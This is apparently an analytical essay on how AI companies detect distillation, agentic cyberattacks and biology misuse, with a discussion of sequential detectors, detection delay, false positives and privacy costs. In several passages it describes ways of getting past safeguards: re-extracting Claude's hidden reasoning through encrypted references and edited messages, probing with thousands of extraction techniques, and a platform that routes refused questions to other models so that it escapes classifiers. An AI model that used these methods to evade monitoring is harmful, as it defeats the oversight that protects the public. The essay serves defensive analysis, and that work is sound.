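The report gives no start date, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out the detection delay, but it does show how little time there was to detect an attack. In one example, the agents took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the victim's internal systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their work. Copying and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams. Claude slowed the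 attackers somewhat by sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second. The detector from the worked run needs 32 queries on average and would have received that many in under 20 seconds. But its score may hardly have risen, because every job looked legitimate, and people needed days to understand what they had found. Anthropic said afterwards that it was prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks.

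A stolen API key, the password that a program uses to send queries, creates a change point in the middle of honest use. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another of the group's break-ins, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. If an alarm ended the three weeks of abuse, it came far too late to prevent an intrusion that fast.

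### Hundreds of queries a day, or six

Distillation gives the defender more time. Anthropic could see the campaigns it disclosed in February partly from the prompts, which were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills. But it relied mostly on other evidence to connect the accounts and name the companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

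In September, Anthropic attributed about 190 million further exchanges to five Chinese companies. For four of them, it gave enough figures to estimate how heavily each account was used. The estimate in the Zhipu row assumes that all the exchanges attributed to Zhipu went through the 273 accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
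| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A usage limit could catch Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's were no more active than an ordinary customer's. A detector that needs 32 queries to classify an account would take under an hour for one of Alibaba's and nearly six days for one of Moonshot's.

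Even that is optimistic for Moonshot, because the queries came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because honest users wrote the questions, a classifier that reads them can barely tell them from ordinary traffic, so D is close to zero and Anthropic needed evidence about the accounts.

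SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. SenseTime did not query Claude to get these transcripts, so a monitor watching its queries would not have seen them being collected. SenseTime did use Claude to write its distillation pipeline and run the training.

One of the September cases is a probing campaign in the strict sense. An unnamed lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning that Claude hides. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked.

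The rejections were strong evidence of probing, and an alarm during the first stage could have kept the lab from reaching the second. If Anthropic's safeguards rejected 90% of the lab's requests and would reject 1% of an honest user's, D would be 3.8. With γ at a million, the first-order delay would then be about four requests from one account. If the lab used a new account for each request, only a monitor that pooled requests across accounts could have combined the evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the lab used or whether the company noticed the test before the larger attack began.

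Alarms seem to have come too late to deny the labs most of the benefit. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Even very small distillation efforts can be useful. A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A single account at Alibaba's peak rate could collect that many answers in six days.

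Anthropic has therefore also tried to make each exchange less useful. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. DeepSeek and Moonshot got around this by saving the encrypted reference that comes with each answer, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning. Editing the messages that come before the reasoning is a common way to make Claude reveal it, so with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

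### After the ban

The chikungunya case shows how an attacker can learn from a classifier without getting a request past it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the virus more transmissible. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would be done at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. When Claude would refuse a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned all the accounts involved.

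The operator returned within days and soon had consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developers then routed biology questions to other, more permissive models. They also wrote an automatic test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject still reached Claude.

This kept Claude from giving dangerous answers, but it also removed the flags that had exposed the platform. A CUSUM on Claude's traffic would have received only acceptable questions from this customer. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

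Other attackers switched to models with weaker safeguards too. The bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model. Companies have a strong reason to share what they find, because each sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own service.

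Several unrelated people may also share one account. Anthropic found an account that a reseller had opened for more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. A running score for the account would have mixed that customer's queries with everyone else's, and a ban would have cut off every customer.

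### A disputed account

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI supported the accusations of distillation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

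Some details in the advisory can't be right. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and connect this with the training of R1 and V3. But both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes its weights, so anyone can run it without querying OpenAI. Their account also differs somewhat from Anthropic's. Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models, while the agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to accept every item in the advisory without other evidence.

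China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In an earlier statement, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the ministry said the United States had no actual evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

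The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic and the agencies both accept that it is legitimate, and AsiaOne notes that it isn't illegal. But Anthropic and the agencies are complaining about false identities, stolen payment cards and breaches of the companies' terms, which the ministry's argument doesn't address. The short interval between releases is weak evidence either way, because MiniMax needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new model, but training on them would have taken longer.

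The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much less certain. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model. Fortune (2026) reports that critics see an uncomfortable similarity between the labs' conduct and how American companies gathered their own training data. That criticism concerns fairness and has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

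### What monitoring costs honest users

Monitoring reduces privacy even when it works. In the September report, Anthropic describes a Kimi user who was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras, and an engineer who had typed in live passwords from several Chinese companies. Both thought they were using a Chinese model, but Moonshot had forwarded their data, and Anthropic's investigators then examined it. As far as Anthropic knows, Moonshot hadn't told them. Exchanges that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained names and contact details from hundreds of Xiaomi's users.

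Some business customers use Claude under zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store their conversations. The chikungunya platform used a service with this arrangement to hide its content, and its users still reached Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining at least some data and checking who the user is.

A compromise may be possible, because a CUSUM stores only one number per account. A company could score each query as it arrives, update the total and delete the query. After an alarm, though, a reviewer could read only what the customer sent next. Monitors that group requests by meaning need to keep more data, and so do investigators who want to connect accounts months later.

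Bans and other safeguards can harm legitimate users. Distillers often use stolen API keys, so a company may ban the account of someone whose key was stolen. Someone who shares a proxy with a banned network may look like part of it. The espionage group posed as security testers, which makes it harder for real testers to get companies to believe them. Anthropic wants to offer its most sensitive biology capabilities through programmes for verified users, which would help established institutions more than a student or an independent researcher.

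The agencies advise AI companies to monitor usage more closely, share more with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones may train on both. But altering answers would be especially hard on the wrongly accused. When campaigns are rare, most flagged accounts can be innocent, and an honest customer who quietly gets worse answers has no decision to appeal. The outcry over silent intervention on Fable 5 suggests that customers would object. If a company does alter answers, it would be safer to wait until an investigation has confirmed the suspicion.

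### Missing figures

Anthropic does not give the dates of the first query, the first alarm and the ban for any of the distillation campaigns. With those dates and a count of the exchanges in between, outsiders could calculate the detection delay. The company can presumably reconstruct both from its logs, at least for customers whose data it keeps. Even if it published the delay for every campaign it caught, the average would understate the true delay, because it would leave out the campaigns that nobody caught.

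False-positive rates per account are harder to find than numbers of bans. Anthropic has published totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals on its transparency pages, but the number of mistaken bans can't be worked out from these. Some innocent users never appeal, perhaps because opening another account is easier, and a reviewer may reject an innocent person's appeal. A company could get a better estimate by having investigators thoroughly examine a random sample of banned accounts, and then publish the share they would reinstate. It would also have to publish how many honest accounts it monitors, because the false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that are wrongly banned.

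In describing its defences against distillation, Anthropic mentions classifiers, behavioural fingerprints and metadata, but not CUSUM or any other formal sequential test. It may use one without saying so. Companies have good reason to keep the details of a classifier secret, since attackers could use them to avoid being flagged. They have less reason to hide how often false alarms occur, because keeping γ secret does little to limit a patient attacker.

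Existing commitments also set no fixed limit on how long detection can take. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, required the company to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from adding meaningfully to an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. That is the right criterion for a detector, but it doesn't specify a number of queries or days. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents. These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long a campaign can go unnoticed.
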